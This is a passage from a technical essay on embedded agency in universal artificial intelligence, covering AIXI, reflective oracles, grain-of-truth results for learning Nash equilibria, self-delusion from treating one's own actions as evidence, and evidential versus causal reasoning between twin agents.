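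All the guarantees require realizability. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that in many settings no model will match the demonstrator exactly, but they think it plausible that a close approximation would do. A guardrail would still work if its set contained any hypothesis that predicts at least as much harm as the truth. But updating on a misspecified class can remove all such hypotheses. In the earlier example of a fair coin and two false hypotheses, one of the two has practically all the weight most of the time. At any practical α, the high-weight set would then contain only that false hypothesis, and the guardrail would output that hypothesis's forecast.

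## What changes when the agent is part of what it predicts?

An agent whose world contains other agents like itself usually loses realizability, because none of its hypotheses can compute what those agents do. Researchers have restored realizability for a modified agent using an idealised device called a reflective oracle. If the agent also predicts its own actions, each action becomes evidence about the world. This evidence can mislead or help the agent, depending on why its actions are correlated with the rest of the world.

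### Does AIXI have to contain itself?

AIXI mixes over lower semicomputable environments, but its own choices are harder to compute than anything in those environments. The mixture therefore excludes any world that contains a second AIXI.

Some critics argue that AIXI could never learn that it exists or can die, and might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. An anonymous specialist on AIXI replied that this argument about AIXI mistakenly cites guarantees for sequence prediction. Those guarantees don't cover untried actions. The specialist also pointed out that humans, too, have to learn that anvils are dangerous.

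The specialist also denies that AIXI needs a hypothesis about its own hardware. Death can be represented as a black image and the lowest reward at every later step, which is a computable environment. If damage to a robot makes its left arm move whenever AIXI orders the right one to move, that is also a computable environment.

The reply is convincing as long as the world reacts to AIXI's actions in a computable way. It doesn't cover a world that contains a second AIXI, because no hypothesis in the class can reproduce the second AIXI's choices.

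### Players who predict each other

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, 1993) studies this problem in game theory, for players who repeat one game forever. Each player knows their own rewards, sees everyone's actions and plays whatever is best given their beliefs about the others' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by doing so.

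Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, then for every ε > 0, with probability 1 the players eventually behave almost exactly as in some ε-Nash equilibrium. The proof relies on merging, which makes each player's forecasts of the others nearly correct, so each player eventually responds to nearly correct forecasts.

Beliefs that satisfy the condition are hard to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Let g_t be the strategy that cooperates until step t, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. If both players believe that the other follows one of these strategies, the best reply is always also one of them.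 Once someone has defected, both should defect forever, and before that a player only has to decide when to defect first.

This no longer holds if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose a player with a discount of 0.9 assigns 80 percent probability to g_5 and 20 percent to tit-for-tat. Defecting at step 5, then returning to cooperation if the opponent cooperated at that step, is better than following any strategy in the enlarged class.

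Adding the missing strategy to the class leads to a loop, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. The addition changes the other player's beliefs and therefore their best reply, which may also be missing from the class. The class has to contain the best replies to beliefs about that same class.

Matching pennies presents another obstacle. Two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If both played deterministic strategies and learned to predict each other, both would win every round, which is impossible. At least one must therefore randomise, but a player who maximises expected reward will do so only if both sides have exactly the same value.

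Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this in 2001 to prove that the players never learn to predict each other when small random amounts from a continuous distribution are added to the rewards. Exact ties then have probability 0, so the players don't randomise. John Nachbar proved in 1997 that several natural requirements on a class of strategies conflict in games of this kind.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

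Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, proposed an oracle that avoids the loop. A program can ask it whether a program T, which may consult the same oracle, prints a 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if T prints a 1 with probability above p, and no if T prints a 0 with probability above 1 − p. In all other cases it may answer at random.

The oracle's freedom to answer at random prevents a paradox. Suppose T queries the oracle about whether T will print a 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so T prints a 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were below 1/2, this probability would be above 1/2 and the oracle would always have to answer yes, so r would be 1. If r were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no, so r would be 0.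 The only consistent value is r = 1/2, at which T prints a 1 half the time. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that consistent answers exist for all questions at once.

The oracle also deals with missing probability. As p rises from 0 to 1, its answers about T switch from yes to no at some point, which we can treat as the probability that T prints a 1. Every program therefore defines a measure, even if it sometimes runs forever without printing anything.

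Leike and colleagues mix over all the environments that programs with access to such an oracle generate in this way. A program with the same oracle can generate the mixture, so the mixture is in its own class. The best action under the mixture is also within reach. Suppose the two available actions have values V(α) and V(β). One writes a program that prints a 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2

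and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but then either action is optimal. Without the oracle, a program could estimate the two values ever more precisely and never find out that they are equal.

The agent that maximises reward under the mixture is therefore itself a program that can call the oracle. A computable game played by several such agents is in the environment class, so each agent gives its true environment positive prior weight.

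Nachbar's result does not apply to the construction because the class contains randomising strategies with no deterministic stand-in, which he requires every such strategy to have. Foster and Young's does not apply because the class is countable, which rules out adding arbitrary real numbers to the rewards. The way the oracle fills in missing probability also adjusts the values finely enough to make the two sides of the coin exactly equal.

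No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approach one in the limit. The program builds tables of answers to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It extends a table if it finds a consistent longer one, and otherwise backtracks. There are only finitely many tables of each size, so it revises each part of the table only finitely often. But, as with M's forecasts, nobody can tell when an answer is close to final.

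### What the 2025 paper adds

The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem follows immediately for agents of this kind. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) objects that the earlier paper neither proved this nor constructed the class of strategies that the theorem needs. The 2025 paper supplies both, and shows that players need not know that their opponents are Bayesian. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers.

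The main step is to construct a mixture over strategies that belongs to the class and dominates every strategy in it. Weights such as 2^(−K) make this harder, because a program can only approximate them from below and they sum to less than 1. Wyeth and colleagues write a program that queries the oracle about the program's own probabilities and uses the answers to rescale its forecasts. Each player then uses this mixture to predict the others and plays the best reply. If the players care almost only about the next reward, they come to play each side in matching pennies with probability close to 1/2, although Bayesian reasoning does not require them to randomise.

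All this assumes that the players know the game. If they have to learn it, a grain of truth is not enough. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the second player always shows heads, while the first repeats heads, heads, tails. The first wins two rounds in three, and each could win every round by changing strategy. But they may never change if they have dogmatic priors, under which each expects any deviation to lead to the lowest possible reward from then on.

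Thompson sampling fixes this for multiple players, as it does for a single agent. If all players use it over the oracle class, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of the best reply tends to 1 in every computable game. This guarantee covers only situations that the players reach. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction from binary symbols to larger alphabets and prove that the sampling strategies are still limit-computable.

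All the players must use the same oracle, which is a serious limitation. Different reflective oracles fill in missing probability differently, so a player with another oracle might not be in the class. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### When an action counts as evidence

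The environments considered so far take actions as inputs and give them no probability. One could instead mix over hypotheses about the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Each hypothesis ν then also predicts the agent's next action a, and the choice of a changes the posterior weights:

w(ν | ha) = w(ν | h) · ν(a | h) / ξ(a | h),

where h is the history so far. A hypothesis gains weight if it made the chosen action likely.

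Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show how a model can go wrong by treating its own actions as evidence. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. If the model then imitates the expert, it picks each box with probability 1/2. But it has learned that the opened box always contains the prize, so it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize in whichever box it picks, when the true probability is 1/2.

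They call such a false belief a delusion, and later evidence need not correct it. In another of their examples, one of five levers gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each other lever with probability 0.1. Suppose an agent imitates this expert without knowing the best lever, and pulls lever 3 three times without a reward:

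| Unrewarded pulls of lever 3 | Probability that lever 3 is best, if pulls count as evidence | The same probability, if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

Each failure divides the odds in favour of lever 3 by three, but counting the pull itself as evidence multiplies them by six. Each failed pull therefore doubles the odds, and the agent grows more confident in lever 3 as it fails. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each method. When pulls counted as evidence, the agent settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs. When they didn't, it favoured the best lever by the end of all three. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic in the table explains the pattern.

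The remedy is to treat each of the agent's past actions as an intervention from outside the model. The agent drops the factor ν(a | h) from its update but keeps the evidence from the percept that follows. AIXI's ordinary mixture already does this. An imitator that updates this way performs Thompson sampling.

Intervening requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box made the prize appear inside it, inferring the prize's position from the agent's own choice would be correct. The two updates also agree if the agent can see whatever the expert knew, and they differ little if the observations soon reveal it. Ortega and colleagues see the same danger in language models, which may treat their own generated text as evidence from someone better informed.

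### What has been proved about the joint mixture

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine an agent they call joint AIXI, which uses the universal mixture to predict its own actions and percepts together. The agent chooses its actions to maximise reward, and no hypothesis in the class generates them, so realizability fails for the joint sequence. They therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

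They prove that learning can then fail in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the product of the probabilities the joint mixture assigns to the correct rewards tends to 0. With AIXI's ordinary mixture, the product stays above a fixed positive number, so the joint mixture does not dominate the ordinary one. The proof adapts the 2011 result on repeated bits, which Bauwens and Kuznetsov caution may not hold for every universal semimeasure. The same caution applies here.

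Rescaling the forecasts so that they add up to 1 removes this failure. In every deterministic computable environment, the rescaled forecast for the correct percept tends to 1, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to stochastic environments, but they leave the question open.

Another fix keeps the joint hypotheses but updates their weights only on percepts. The resulting mixture dominates AIXI's ordinary mixture, so joint hypotheses are not a problem in themselves.

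None of these results shows that joint AIXI behaves badly. Its policy might never produce the adversarial sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it learns to act well in reasonable environments. Their theorems are about forecasts, so the stories about agents that destroy themselves remain informal. Wyeth and Hutter regard AIXI with a reflective oracle as an excellent answer to the learning problem, because its own actions then fall within its hypothesis class. But that agent has unlimited computing power, and they are unsure how it would treat improvements to itself.

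Wyeth and colleagues use the oracle for a related agent, Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future behaviour instead of planning it. It picks the action that would be best if it then behaved as it predicts. An earlier paper on Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's policy is in the class it mixes over, and reflective oracles provide a class where this is true. The earlier paper's argument that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI also needs a technical condition about untried actions, and nobody has shown that this condition holds for any class.

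### Agents that expect others to act as they do

Meulemans and colleagues make good use of the evidence that an agent's own actions provide. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself. If two agents run similar programs, each agent's actions are evidence about what the other will do.

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Take the rewards from before, and suppose an agent gives weight s to the hypothesis that its twin does the same as it does, and 1 − s to the hypothesis that the twin chooses independently. Under both hypotheses, each player cooperates with probability 1/2. If the agent counts its own action as evidence, it expects

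- 1 + s from cooperating, because the twin then cooperates with probability (1 + s)/2, and
- 2 − s from defecting, because the twin then cooperates with probability (1 − s)/2.

The agent therefore cooperates if s is above 1/2. If it instead treats its action as an intervention, the twin cooperates with probability 1/2 whether the agent cooperates or defects. Cooperating is then worth 1 and defecting 2, so the agent defects whatever s is.

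This resembles the example with the boxes, except that there the expert's choice was linked to the prize by knowledge that the imitator lacks, so the link disappears when the imitator chooses. Two copies of a program still produce the same output when one of them is the agent making the choice, so the agent is correct to predict that its twin will match it. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether the agent should act on that prediction. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, while causal decision theory counts only what the action causes and recommends defecting. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view.

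Meulemans and colleagues propose two solution concepts to replace the Nash equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given its own beliefs about the universe, including how its actions are correlated with other agents' actions. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given the true similarities between the agents. They prove that their agents come within any ε of a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth. Reaching an embedded equilibrium requires additional conditions.

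The grain of truth must now cover the agent's own policy as well as its environment. Meulemans and colleagues provide this by constructing a universal predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor, as an alternative to reflective oracles. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem doesn't contradict this result, because it involves an adversary whose actions need not come from any hypothesis in the class.

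A simplicity prior also favours hypotheses in which agents are similar. If one agent's program takes 100 bits, two unrelated agents of that length take about 200, but two copies take little more than 100. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under their universal prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. This is a reason to expect some similarity before seeing any data, but it doesn't show that a particular opponent is similar.

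Convergence to a subjective equilibrium is also a weak guarantee, because beliefs about untried actions can stay wrong. An agent that wrongly believes its twin chooses independently may never correct that belief if both settle on defecting, and each then keeps receiving 1 per round instead of 2.
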